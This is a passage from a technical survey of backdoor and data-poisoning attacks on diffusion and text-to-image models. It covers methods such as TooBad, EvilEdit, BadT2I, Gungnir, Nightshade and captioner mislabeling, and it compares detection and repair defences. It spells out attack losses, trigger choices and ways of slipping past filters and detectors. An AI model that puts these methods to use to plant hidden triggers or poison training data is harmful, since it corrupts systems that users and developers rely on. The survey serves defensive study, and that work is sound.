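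The lower FIDs don't mean that a backdoor improves a model, because the fine-tuned models had 50 more passes of training than the untouched one. The fair comparison is with a model given the same extra training on clean data. Chou and colleagues report an FID of 28.6 for that model and call it better than 14.8, but lower is better, so one of the two statements is presumably a mistake. Without the correct value, we don't know how much the backdoor affects image quality. The effect does seem small at moderate poison rates. On larger CelebA-HQ faces, a model with 20% poisoned examples had an FID of 7.4, against 8.4 for the original.

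TrojDiff can also target a whole class of images. On CelebA, its success rate reached 96.9% when the target class was part of the normal training data, and was always above 98% when the class came from outside it. When the target was a single image, the mean squared error was about 0.0001. Chen, Song and Li report that images generated from ordinary noise lost almost no quality.

BadDiffusion assumes the slow original sampler, and its trigger mostly fails with DDIM and other fast samplers. *VillanDiffusion* (2023) adds a correction term to the loss to fix this. With a 20% poison rate, a hat as the target and DDIM as the sampler, the SSIM between the output and the target rose from 0.006 with BadDiffusion's loss to 1.00. Three other fast samplers gave nearly the same result. According to *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark of these attacks, VillanDiffusion also covers text-conditioned models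 and score-based models, a closely related design.

### How low the poison rate can go

All these attacks use an arbitrary trigger, such as a square or a stop sign. Truong and Le (2026) noticed in *TooBad* that models learn some triggers much faster than others. Before planting the backdoor, they therefore search for a trigger to which the clean model already responds with an output near the target, so that training has less to change. The table shows how often the triggered output matched the target on CIFAR-10. UIBDiffusion is an earlier attack that also uses an inconspicuous trigger.

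| Poison rate | VillanDiffusion | UIBDiffusion | TooBad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 5% | 38% | 16% | 98% |
| 10% | 96% | 74% | 99% |

Truong and Le ran all three attacks themselves, but VillanDiffusion's partial success at a 5% poison rate and high success at 10% agree well with Chou and colleagues' earlier results for BadDiffusion. On CelebA-HQ, TooBad succeeded 98% of the time at a 5% poison rate, compared with 32% for VillanDiffusion. Score-based models were harder to backdoor. TooBad reached 69% success on them only when a quarter of the data was poisoned, and the other two attacks had no success at poison rates below 50%.

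A poison rate of 0.2% on CIFAR-10 is 100 images out of 50,000, and it is tempting to conclude that a stranger could plant 100 pictures on the web and wait. TooBad doesn't show that. Its 100 examples work because the training program noises them with the trigger mixed in, according to the formula above. Someone else's program would noise the same pictures in the normal way and teach the model no connection with the trigger. (Attackers who supply only data need other methods.)

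An attacker who runs the training can choose the poison rate, so a low rate matters mainly because it disturbs the model less and saves time. At a poison rate of 5%, TooBad came close to full success within five passes over the data, while the older attacks needed 30 to 50. Based on Truong and Le's timings, five passes on CIFAR-10 take about 12 minutes, and choosing the trigger takes another five.

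### Reconstructing the trigger

Most defences for these models begin with trigger inversion, in which the defender tries to work out the trigger from the weights. This is probably possible because BadDiffusion's loss trains the network to include a multiple of r in its prediction when r is in the input, so a defender can search for a pattern that has this effect. Elijah and TERD reconstruct a trigger and use it to decide whether the model has a backdoor. Elijah also retrains the model to undo the shift that the trigger causes. Diff-Cleanse inverts the trigger and then prunes the parts of the network that carry the backdoor.

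Truong and Le tested Elijah, TERD and their own earlier defence, PureDiffusion. Each cell lists the share of backdoors that the defence caught (the TPR), followed by the defence's accuracy.

| Defence | VillanDiffusion | UIBDiffusion | TooBad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elijah | 15%, 32% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| TERD | 86%, 91% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| PureDiffusion | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

The zero accuracies are hard to interpret, because a detector that never raises the alarm is still right about every clean case and should score above zero if the test contained any. It apparently did, since accuracy and TPR differ in the VillanDiffusion column. Either the three defences also misclassified every clean case, or Truong and Le counted a failed reconstruction as an error throughout. The TPR of 0% is evidence against trigger inversion either way, but the attack's designers ran the test, and the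 defences' designers might get different results.

All these methods require access to the model's weights, and they work only if the trigger leaves a mark strong enough to recover. They don't require knowledge of the target, which makes them more practical than the search that Rawat and colleagues ran on GANs.

Pruning has had mixed success. Chou and colleagues adapted a pruning method designed for classifiers, which perturbs the weights and checks whether the model collapses towards the target. The result depended heavily on the learning rate, and they call the method unstable. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) add in *Backdoor Sentinel* that pruning, editing and retraining can all lower image quality considerably.

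Clipping, a much simpler measure, stopped BadDiffusion. Chou and colleagues found by accident that the backdoor fails if the sampler clips its estimate of the finished image to the valid range of pixel values at every step. At a poison rate of 20%, this lowered the SSIM between output and target from 1.00 to 0.28 and left the FID unchanged. The defender needs to control the sampling program but doesn't have to know the trigger. Chou and colleagues expect that stronger attacks may get around clipping.

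### Watching the noise predictions over time

An auditor often can't get the weights. Backdoor Sentinel is meant for that situation and looks at what the model does while it generates. When a model denoises normally, its predictions change little from one step to the next. A trigger forces it off its usual path, and at some steps the prediction jumps. The auditor measures

$$\text{TNC}_t = \text{MSE}(\hat\varepsilon_t,\, \hat\varepsilon_{t-1})$$

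the mean squared difference between the noise predictions at neighbouring steps. A baseline from 500 clean samples shows how large this difference normally is at each step, and an input that exceeds the limit counts as suspicious. The provider can then retrain the model on just the steps where the jump occurred.

Wang and colleagues report that detection accuracy across five attacks was on average 11% higher than with earlier defences. The repair disabled 98.5% of triggered samples but slightly reduced image quality.

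The method needs gray-box access. Wang and colleagues imagine a contract under which the provider hands over its logs of noise predictions. They also define the measure for a model that receives a prompt, so we can infer little from their results about models without text, which BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and TooBad mainly attack. A jump occurs only when someone submits the trigger, so Backdoor Sentinel can catch a backdoor in use but can't certify before release that a model has none, which trigger inversion tries to do.

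### Who supplies the starting noise?

Both aims of the attack are easy to meet in experiments, where the same person trains the model and supplies the trigger. In practice, an attacker who runs the model themselves gains nothing from a backdoor, because they could make the target image directly. The backdoor is useful only if the target appears on someone else's system, where the attacker usually doesn't control the input noise and so can't supply the trigger.

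An attacker could plausibly control the training. Chou and colleagues describe a user who downloads a fine-tuned model from a public platform and accepts it after checking its FID. They cite Waifu Diffusion, a third party's version of Stable Diffusion, as an example of a model people take on trust. But this user generates pictures with their own random noise, so the attacker doesn't choose it. Customers of a commercial website usually can't choose the noise either.

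Rawat and colleagues suggest a way around this for GANs. A random number generator's output is predictable to anyone who knows its seed, the number that starts it. An attacker can publish the model with sample code that fixes the seed, and choose as the trigger a latent code that this seed will produce. A victim who runs this code then gets the target. This is harder with BadDiffusion, because no practical number of seeds would yield noise with a grey square in it. The sample code would have to add the square, and anyone reading the code could see that. An insider at the victim's company could also supply the noise, but someone with that much access may have simpler ways to do harm.

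Rawat and colleagues argue that an attacker with no control over the input can still damage a company by revealing that its model can produce an offensive picture. They expect a compliance officer to shut the model down at once and have everything built with it checked. They may be right, but the company could reply that no customer would ever have seen the picture, and the attacker would have to explain how they knew which input produces it.

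The threat is more realistic where the model takes an image as its input. BadDiffusion also works on inpainting, in which a model restores the missing parts of a picture. In Chou and colleagues' tests, the model repaired ordinary pictures but produced the target when the damaged picture contained the trigger. Services that repair or edit photographs accept such pictures from anyone, so the person who tampered with the model can later submit the trigger as an ordinary customer. Salem and colleagues' attack on autoencoders poses a similar risk, because companies use autoencoders to detect fraud and other anomalies, and the fraudster supplies the data that the model examines. Most text-to-image services take no picture, but an attacker can put the trigger in the prompt.

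## Text triggers and image style as trigger or target

Any customer of a text-to-image service can type a trigger into the prompt. In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) suggest that a harmless-looking prompt containing the trigger could pass a filter for pornographic requests and still produce a pornographic picture. People could also use the trigger unknowingly, for instance by copying a prompt from a website.

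"Style backdoor" refers to two different attacks. In BadT2I (Zhai and colleagues), style is the target, and a trigger in the prompt makes the model produce, for example, a black-and-white photograph or a watercolour. *Gungnir* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses style as the trigger. When a user uploads a picture in a certain artistic style for the model to rework, the model returns an image that the attacker chose.

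### Where a text trigger can sit

Stable Diffusion's text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which the denoiser uses in its cross-attention layers. Attackers have compromised both the encoder and these layers.

Rickrolling the Artist, the first backdoor for text-to-image models, changes the text encoder. Its trigger is a single foreign letter that looks like a Latin one. The attacker retrains the encoder to give any prompt containing this letter the same vectors as a prompt the attacker has chosen, and to encode other prompts as before. The attack doesn't change the denoiser, so the backdoor can transfer to any model that uses the same encoder. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, put one infected encoder into Stable Diffusion v1.4, v1.5 and a third party's fine-tuned version. However, the attacker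 can only produce images that the denoiser could already have drawn from some prompt.

Personalization tools make these attacks easier. Textual Inversion, for example, teaches a model a new word by learning a vector for it from a few pictures, such as photographs of the user's own dog. An attacker can supply pictures that don't match the word. In *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024) needed only four photographs of a dog breed to make a model generate dogs every time it was given a phrase about a car.

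EvilEdit needs no pictures and no training. A cross-attention layer multiplies each text vector by a matrix W. EvilEdit looks for a new matrix W* that treats the trigger's vector c_tr as W treated the vector c_ta of the target, but otherwise stays close to W. It minimises

$$\|W^* c_{tr} - W c_{ta}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W^* - W\|^2$$

This problem has an exact solution, W*, which the attacker calculates directly. W* gives the same result as W for every vector at right angles to c_tr, which helps to explain why ordinary pictures hardly change. The original paper's title gives the time needed as one second.

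BadT2I trains the denoiser, which takes the most work. The table sets the four attacks side by side.

| Attack | Part altered | What the attacker needs besides the model | Success rate | FID on ordinary prompts, clean model and backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling the Artist | text encoder | prompts and some training | 97–100% | no clean figure |
| Textual Inversion | vector of a word or phrase | four pictures | 100% | no clean figure |
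| BadT2I | denoiser | captioned pictures and four large GPUs, for up to two hours in the quickest case | 60–99% | 12.97 and 12.75–13.44 |
| EvilEdit | cross-attention weights | nothing | 80% | 19.07 and 18.82 |

The success rate for EvilEdit comes from Wang and colleagues, the rate for Textual Inversion from Chew and colleagues, and the range for Rickrolling from both Chew and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues. These groups counted successes differently and computed FID on different sets of pictures, so small differences between rows mean little. In the last two rows, the backdoor has almost no effect on ordinary pictures.

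### Style as the target

To plant a style, the attacker doesn't need a single picture in that style, because the clean model already knows how to produce it. BadT2I keeps a frozen copy of the clean denoiser, written ε̂ below, and trains the new denoiser ε_θ to imitate it:

$$L = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{tr}) - \hat\epsilon(z_t,t,c_{style})\|^2 + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \hat\epsilon(z_t,t,c)\|^2$$

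Here z_t is a noisy latent and c is an ordinary encoded caption. The caption c_tr also contains the trigger, and c_style has words such as "watercolor painting" added at the end. The first term trains the model to treat the trigger as a request for a watercolour. The second keeps the model close to the clean model on ordinary captions.

The same framework can plant two other targets: a small patch in the corner of the picture or a swap of one object for another. Zhai and colleagues tested all three targets on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and used classifiers to check whether each attack had succeeded.

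| Target | Success rate | FID on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | – | 12.97 |
| Patch, three designs | 88.5–98.8% | 13.00–13.44 |
| Cat in place of dog | 65.8% | 12.75 |
| Bicycle in place of motorbike | 73.0% | 12.95 |
| Black-and-white photo | 75.7% | 13.16 |
| Watercolour | 60.1% | 13.25 |
| Oil painting | 64.9% | 13.16 |

The patch was easier to plant than an object or a style and took a quarter as many training steps. But the object backdoor generalised in a way that a patch can't. A model that had learned to draw cats when asked for dogs also drew a kitten when asked for a "puppy", a word that wasn't in its backdoor training.

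The attacker has to control the training, as with TooBad, even though the paper's title refers to data poisoning. Someone who only contributes pictures can't add a frozen copy to another person's training loss.

### Style as the trigger

Gungnir attacks image-to-image generation, in which the program adds noise to a user's picture and the denoiser turns the result into a new picture, guided by a prompt. In their main tests, Zhang and colleagues used the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* as the trigger and a fixed image as the target. They used another generator, SDXL, to make training pictures of everyday scenes in that style. The attacker doesn't add a patch to the picture, put an unusual word in the prompt or alter the starting noise.

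Zhang and colleagues first tried the usual method, which pairs trigger pictures with the target and trains the denoiser to predict the added noise. The backdoor did not work, and the model's ordinary pictures got much worse. A patch looks the same in every poisoned example, but a harbour and a bicycle painted in the same style have hardly any pixels in common. According to Zhang and colleagues, this variety makes the network lose information about the overall style, so training has no stable signal.

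The first remedy trains the denoiser to predict the difference between the noisy picture and the target, instead of the noise, when the picture is in the trigger style. At each step, the sampling program subtracts a fraction of this prediction, which removes that fraction of the current picture and adds the same fraction of the target. After enough steps, mostly the target is left.

This went too far, and the model produced the target for every input. In the noisiest steps, so little of the original picture remains that a picture in the trigger style looks like any other. The network had therefore learned to treat noise itself as the trigger. The second remedy limits the backdoor training to the less noisy steps, where the style is still visible. Including more steps makes the attack succeed more often, but beyond some point the model again treats noise as the trigger.

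Zhang and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data and tested Stable Diffusion v1.5, v2.1 and Realistic Vision v4.0, a third-party model. They report a success rate of 61.5%, which they call "slightly lower" than for earlier attacks. That understates the gap, since their own comparison gives 90% for TrojDiff, 97% for Rickrolling and 99.5% for VillanDiffusion. They attribute the failures mainly to the models, which often don't carry the input's style over into the new picture. The backdoor succeeded much more often with an extra module that makes the model keep to the style.

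Two detectors, Elijah and TERD, caught 0% of the Gungnir backdoors, even though Zhang and colleagues gave them 50 trigger pictures along with the prompts and the resulting images. In the same comparison, they caught 98–100% of the TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion backdoors. The Gungnir result is limited evidence of stealth, because both detectors work by reconstructing a fixed pattern, and a style has none. It shows that tools made for one kind of trigger can miss another, but not how Gungnir would fare against a detector that monitors generation for unusual behaviour.

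### Would honest users set off the trigger?

Many people upload pictures in Van Gogh's style or ask for the style in prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that the backdoor, which uploaded images in that style trigger, also works in ordinary text-to-image generation when the prompt merely requests the style. They count this as a strength because the attacker needs no special phrase that a filter could look for.

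A style trigger also makes the backdoor easy to discover by accident. Suppose a service receives 10,000 pictures a day, of which 50 are in the trigger style (both numbers are invented). At a success rate of 61.5%, about 31 customers a day would get the same unrelated image back, and some would surely complain. By contrast, hardly anybody types the foreign letter that Rickrolling uses as a trigger into an English prompt by chance.

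Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the target appears by accident, for example in response to other paintings with thick brushstrokes. They report FID, computed from 4,096 captions of everyday photographs, but few such captions would ask for a painting, and a stray target in one picture out of several hundred would barely change the score. Real paintings might also set off the trigger more or less often than SDXL's imitations.

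Users who set off the trigger by accident can hurt or help the attacker, depending on the attack's purpose. An attacker who wants to keep a secret way past a content filter may lose it after the first complaint. Every accident helps an attacker who wants strangers to see an advertisement or an insult, though that attacker might do better with no trigger at all, as in branding attacks through training data.

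Text triggers can also activate on the wrong prompts. When Zhai and colleagues used a short phrase of common words, the target patch also appeared for prompts that contained only some of the words. They fixed this, at least in the examples they show, by training the model to behave normally on such prompts. This would presumably be harder with a style, because an attacker can't list all of its near misses.

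### Detecting triggered prompts

Most detectors for text backdoors examine a prompt while the model is processing it, so they can stop a trigger that someone submits but can't establish that a downloaded model is free of backdoors before it is used.

T2IShield looks for backdoor triggers by measuring how similar the attention maps of a prompt's words are. Each word's map shows how strongly each part of the picture draws on that word. In a normal picture of a dog on a beach, the maps for "dog" and "beach" differ, but a trigger that overrides the whole prompt makes the maps look alike. Chew and colleagues did not find this pattern in Textual Inversion backdoors, so T2IShield would probably miss them.

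The team behind T2IShield later developed dynamic attention analysis, which measures how the maps change from step to step. It concentrates on the marker that the text encoder puts at the end of every prompt, whose vector summarises the whole text. During normal generation, attention soon moves from this summary to the individual words, so the marker's map changes faster than theirs. With a trigger in the prompt, it changes more slowly. If M_i^t is the map of token i at step t and there are L tokens, the simpler version of the score is

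$$s = \sum_t \Big( \|M_{end}^{t+1} - M_{end}^{t}\| - \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i \neq end} \|M_i^{t+1} - M_i^{t}\| \Big)$$

A low score suggests a trigger. A second version also models how the maps influence one another, which raised the average AUROC over five attacks from 0.86 to 0.88. Both versions need only the first five or six of 50 denoising steps, so the provider can stop before generating the full image. Wang and colleagues measured 0.3 to 0.4 seconds per prompt, compared with about 3 seconds for T2IShield.

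UFID is the only black-box method here, since it needs only the generated pictures. It generates pictures from 15 variations of the prompt and compares them. If the pictures hardly differ, something is overriding the prompt. The check takes 47 seconds per prompt. It works better on backdoors with one fixed output than on those that replace one object with another, such as a dog with a cat, because the rest of the picture still follows the prompt.

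These three methods all start from something that backdoors do. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, a paper from September, start from normal generation instead. At each step, their method, NDDL, condenses the attention maps, the latent array and the predicted noise into a list of numbers, r_t. A small network F, trained only on harmless prompts, predicts the next list from the current one, and a large error counts as a sign of a trigger. If F is never wrong by more than η, and a trigger pushes the next list off course by δ, then

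$$\text{error on a harmless prompt} \leq \eta, \qquad \text{error on a triggered prompt} \geq \|\delta\| - \eta$$

The two cannot overlap when ‖δ‖ is greater than 2η. However, this argument depends on the limit η also holding along triggered runs, and F was not trained on such runs, so the support for NDDL comes from experiments.

In an experiment on BadT2I, each of the three kinds of measurement had an accuracy of only 59% to 64% alone, but together they reached 99%. Li and colleagues also compared NDDL with UFID, T2IShield and two newer detectors, NaviT2I and STEDF. The table combines their results on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with those of Wang and colleagues on v1.4, for the three attacks that both studies used. For T2IShield and dynamic attention analysis, the rows from Wang and colleagues show the better of two versions.

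| Detector | Tested by | Rickrolling, AUROC | EvilEdit, AUROC | BadT2I, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | Wang and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| T2IShield | Li and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| UFID | Wang and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| UFID | Li and colleagues | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Dynamic attention analysis | Wang and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| NaviT2I | Li and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
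| STEDF | Li and colleagues | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| NDDL | Li and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The two studies report very different results for the detectors they both tested. UFID is nearly perfect on Rickrolling in one and barely better than guessing in the other, and T2IShield has trouble with BadT2I in only one of them. The difference between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 is unlikely to be the reason, because the two versions are so similar. The test prompts also differed. Wang and colleagues made each harmless prompt by deleting the trigger from a triggered one, and they discarded attacks that had failed. Li and colleagues sampled prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection. The studies may also have planted different targets. T2IShield's own designers obtained its poor scores on EvilEdit and BadT2I, so careless testing of a rival's method doesn't explain them.

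NDDL's lead over the older methods is therefore less certain than the table suggests, and Li and colleagues did not compare it with dynamic attention analysis. NDDL's clearest advantage over STEDF was on STEBA, a newer attack, where NDDL was 96.8% accurate and STEDF was 89.3% accurate.

The threshold also matters. Wang and colleagues also tested IBA, an attack whose trigger is the structure of the sentence. One version of T2IShield had an AUROC of 0.94 against IBA but caught fewer than 1% of the triggered prompts at its preset threshold. NDDL sets its threshold using only harmless prompts, which a defender can do in practice.

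There is less evidence on newer models. On SDXL, NDDL's accuracy was 97% to 99% on five attacks. Li and colleagues tested only Rickrolling on Stable Diffusion v3.5, which uses a transformer in place of the U-Net. NDDL's accuracy there was 91.2%, NaviT2I's was 83.8% and UFID's was 42.2%, which is worse than chance. On PixArt-α, which also uses a transformer, NDDL's accuracy was 92.3%.

These accuracies come from tests with equal numbers of harmless and triggered prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger, a detector that wrongly flags 2% of harmless prompts would raise about 200 false alarms for each triggered prompt. Neither study reports a true positive rate at a low false positive rate, which would show whether a stricter threshold helps.

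Wang and colleagues also tested their detector against an attacker who knows about it. When they adapted EvilEdit to avoid detection, the detector's AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, while the attack's success rate dropped from 80% to 56%. This is encouraging, although a determined attacker might evade the detector better than its designers did. Li and colleagues report no such test for NDDL.

Neither study includes a trigger in the style of an uploaded image. T2IShield and dynamic attention analysis would probably miss Gungnir, because they examine how the model uses the words of the prompt, and in this attack the prompt can be harmless. UFID might catch it, since the target is always the same picture. NDDL and Backdoor Sentinel, which checks for jumps in the noise predictions, also look promising. Gungnir's denoiser stops predicting noise partway through generation, and a detector that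 tracks those predictions should pick up the change. These expectations still need to be tested.

### Disarming the prompt and repairing the model

A provider can also alter every prompt slightly to try to break any trigger in it. Chew and colleagues replaced words with synonyms or translations, introduced small misspellings and changed foreign letters into the Latin ones they resemble. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, this reduced the success rate of Rickrolling and Textual Inversion from 100% to 0%. VillanDiffusion still succeeded 28% to 30% of the time, down from at least 99%.

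This works because planting the backdoor moves the trigger's vector away from those of similar phrases. Before the attack, a phrase and its misspelled version have similar vectors. Textual Inversion moves the phrase's vector to the target but doesn't move the misspelled version's, so the misspelled version still means what the user intended. The defence requires neither access to the model's weights nor knowledge of the trigger. However, a trigger in the sentence structure might survive, since replacing words with synonyms doesn't change the structure. Chew and colleagues also did not test the defence against BadT2I or EvilEdit.

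They take a drop in FID, for example from 41 to 31 with Rickrolling, as a sign that the changes do little harm. But FID doesn't measure whether each picture matches its prompt, so it would not reveal that translation had dropped a word from a customer's request.

Repairing the model itself is harder. Zhai and colleagues continued to train a BadT2I model on ordinary captioned pictures, as a user might after downloading it, and the patch still appeared after 10,000 steps. It disappeared quickly when they added the trigger to some captions in the same position as during the attack, but the backdoor faded much more slowly when they placed the trigger in random positions.

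*Sealing The Backdoor* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues, 2025) also requires the defender to know the trigger, but not to have a clean model or any of the original training data. A backdoored model still works normally when the trigger is absent, so the method uses self-distillation to train the model to respond to a prompt with the trigger as it does to the same prompt without it. The basic version matches the predicted noise, and the fuller versions also match the attention maps. The trigger has no attention map in the clean prompt, so the defender must choose one for it.

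| Repair method | Patch removed | Black-and-white style removed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean pictures, with the trigger in the captions | 97% | 81% |
| Concept erasure, an existing method for removing unwanted content | 20% | 59% |
| Self-distillation, noise only | 97% | 90% |
| Self-distillation with attention, random noise as the trigger's map | 100% | 85% |
| Self-distillation with attention, blank map | 98% | 93% |
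| Self-distillation with attention, map of a random word | 45% | 76% |

The paper's abstract reports 100% for patches and 93% for styles, but these results come from two different versions of the method. A defender has to choose one, and the blank map looks like the best compromise. Each percentage is based on human judgments of 100 prompts, so the gain from 90% to 93% could be chance. The style figures also overstate how well every method works, because they include pictures that would have been clean without any repair. In the original tests by Zhai and colleagues, the black-and-white backdoor failed about a quarter of the time. The blank-map version did not lower automated image-quality scores. All these tests used BadT2I on Stable Diffusion v1.4.

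Zhang and colleagues tried only one way to remove the Gungnir backdoor. They fine-tuned the backdoored model on pictures in five styles, including the trigger style, and the backdoor remained after a limited number of steps. They estimate that erasing it completely would take far more data and computation than planting it did.

A defender might use NDDL to find the trigger of a text backdoor. NDDL replaces each word of a suspicious prompt in turn with a word that carries little meaning, such as "the", and checks whether the prediction error falls. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, Li and colleagues recovered every part of the trigger in 98.8% of cases when it was a single token and in 89.2% when it was a whole sentence. A provider could then unlearn the trigger by self-distillation, but neither group has tried combining the two methods, and the provider could start only after someone had used the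 trigger.

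## Poisoned samples in someone else's training data

An attacker who only posts pictures on the web can influence which pictures the model is trained on and, sometimes, which words accompany them, but not how the developer trains the model.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) found that an attacker could buy enough web domains for $1,000 to replace suitable images in LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images in a local copy, or 0.00025% of the collection, made CLIP misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. CLIP doesn't generate images, so this result doesn't show how the attack would affect an image generator.

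### Why a single word is easy to poison

Poisoning a classifier typically requires poisoned samples to make up close to 20% of the training set, which would be impractical in a collection of billions. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) instead attack one word at a time. They found that over 92% of the nouns in the captions of 600 million LAION images each occurred with fewer than 240,000 images (0.04%). A model learns about harps mainly from images with "harp" in the caption, so an attacker who wants to change what it learns about harps has to outweigh only those images.

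A Nightshade image looks like one thing to a person and like another to the model. To damage the word "dog", the attacker takes a real photograph of a dog, x, and a typical picture of a cat, x_a. The attacker then looks for a small change δ to the photograph that makes the model's encoder E represent it almost like the cat:

$$\min_\delta \; \|E(x+\delta) - E(x_a)\|^2 \quad \text{with } \delta \text{ too small to notice}$$

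The caption still says "dog" and the picture looks like a dog, so a person who checks the pair finds nothing wrong. But the denoiser works on the encoder's latents, and it learns that "dog" goes with the latents of a cat. Because the poisoned pictures all imitate typical cats, they push the model in roughly the same direction, so the attacker needs fewer of them than if they were random cat pictures captioned "dog".

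Shan and colleagues report that fewer than 100 poisoned samples can take over a prompt in SDXL. They continued SDXL's training on 100,000 clean images with the poison mixed in, rather than training it from scratch. A noun that occurs in 0.04% of captions would have about 40 clean images in that set, so 100 poisoned ones would outnumber them by more than two to one. In a full training run on 600 million images, the same noun would have 240,000 clean images. The experiment is therefore good evidence that developers who regularly update a model with fresh web images are exposed, but much weaker evidence that 100 images could corrupt a word in a model trained from scratch.

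The damage also spreads to words that the attacker didn't target. Poisoning "dog" affected "puppy" and "husky", and poisoning "fantasy art" affected prompts for dragons. The text encoder gives related words similar vectors, so a denoiser that learns a wrong response to one word tends to give it for related words too. The BadT2I backdoor also carried over from "dog" to "puppy". When Shan and colleagues poisoned a few hundred unrelated concepts in one model, the model stopped producing sensible pictures for prompts in general.

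### Turning the captioner against the model

Developers increasingly replace web captions with captions written by a vision-language model, a language model that can also process images. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) examines how developers captioned the training data of 13 image generators. Three had no usable documentation. Among the other ten, every model since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023 used an automatic captioner, and all but OpenAI's and Google's used one that anyone can download.

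Replacing the original captions with machine-written ones makes the oldest kind of poisoning useless. If an attacker posts a picture of a statue with the caption "cat", the captioner writes "statue" and the sample becomes harmless. Nightshade still works because its pictures need the correct caption, but the attacker must know how the victim model represents images. Wu and colleagues expect pictures made for one model to have little effect on others.

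Their own attack makes the captioner mislabel the image. The attacker alters the statue picture slightly so that the captioner's internal features resemble those of a cat picture, and the captioner describes a cat. The generator then trains on a picture of an ordinary statue with the wrong caption. The attack works regardless of how the generator represents images, and one altered picture can poison the training data of every developer who uses the same captioner.

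The attack produced the intended wrong caption more than 70% of the time on three public captioners. When Wu and colleagues trained SD 2.1, SDXL and FLUX on the resulting image-caption pairs, 94% to 99% of their attacks on particular prompts succeeded. For example, a request for a cow produced sunflowers. The altered pictures were even more effective than ordinary pictures with wrong captions. A version designed to transfer to captioners the attacker can't inspect succeeded over 73% of the time against services from Google and Microsoft.

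These percentages describe different stages and shouldn't be read as one success rate. An attacker first has to get the pictures into the collection, then fool the captioner, and only the pairs that pass both steps can poison the generator. If the captioner is wrong 70% of the time, 100 altered pictures yield about 70 poisoned pairs and 30 correctly captioned statues, which don't corrupt what the generator learns about "cat".

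### Reassembling a protected picture

*The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who owns the copyright in a picture and wants a model to reproduce it, so as to sue the developer. The picture itself never enters the training data. The method, SilentBadDiffusion, divides the picture into about five recognisable elements and places each in several new pictures, with captions that always describe the element in the same words. A model trained on these pictures learns which element each phrase describes. A prompt that contains all the phrases then makes the model put the elements back together.

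The attack counts as successful if an automated copy detector rates the output's similarity to the protected picture above 0.5. When poisoned samples made up 5% of the data used to fine-tune Stable Diffusion v1.4, 17% of the outputs for the trigger prompt passed this threshold for protected pictures from the image generator Midjourney, and 9% did for Pokémon pictures. At 15% poison, the rates were 55% and 37%.

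The Pokémon figures are also doubtful because the similarity threshold of 0.5 seems too low for such a uniform set of drawings. A protected Pokémon's closest match among the clean training pictures had an average similarity of 0.49, so an output could pass the threshold just by showing a similar Pokémon. The poisoned pictures, at 0.44, resembled the target less than its closest clean match did, which supports the claim that a filter looking for near-copies would miss them.

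Wang and colleagues started with an average of 118 poisoned pictures per target. They enlarged the clean dataset in one test and removed some of the poisoned pictures in another.

| Clean pictures | Poisoned pictures | Share of poison | Outputs that pass as copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 118 | 2.34% | 25.2% |
| 10,000 | 118 | 1.19% | 15.7% |
| 10,000 | 59 | 0.60% | 6.9% |
| 30,000 | 118 | 0.40% | 4.6% |
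| 10,000 | 36 | 0.36% | 3.7% |
| 60,000 | 118 | 0.20% | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 6 | 0.06% | 0% |

The rate follows the poisoned share of the collection much more closely than the number of poisoned pictures, so an attacker would need more pictures for a larger collection. The table gives no reason to expect 118 poisoned pictures to work among billions. But a copyright owner may need only one convincing copy. At a rate of 1.1%, generating 100 pictures would produce about one, which is easy with a model the attacker can download.

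The title's claim about stronger models is based on five versions of Stable Diffusion. At 10% poison, the success rate on Midjourney targets rose from 18% for v1.1 to 48% for v1.4, then fell slightly to 45% for v1.5. Better models are better at combining several elements in one picture, and the attack exploits this ability. However, all five versions are closely related, and v1.4 may have differed in ways unrelated to strength.

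SilentBadDiffusion also shows that a model can closely reproduce a picture without training on it. The model trained only on other pictures, supplied by the owner, that contained parts of the original. A close match is therefore weaker evidence that a model trained on the picture itself. A developer accused of copying would have good reason to search the training data for pictures that share single elements with the supposed original.

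### Can poisoning make a model leak other people's data?

*From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* (Pan, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested the simplest form of poisoning on diffusion models. The researchers added a visible trigger to some training pictures and gave them wrong captions, without changing the training procedure. The models then produced pictures that didn't match the prompt, and the trigger could appear in a larger share of their outputs than of their training pictures. When the researchers put the trigger on pictures that appeared several times in the data, the models also reproduced training pictures more closely.

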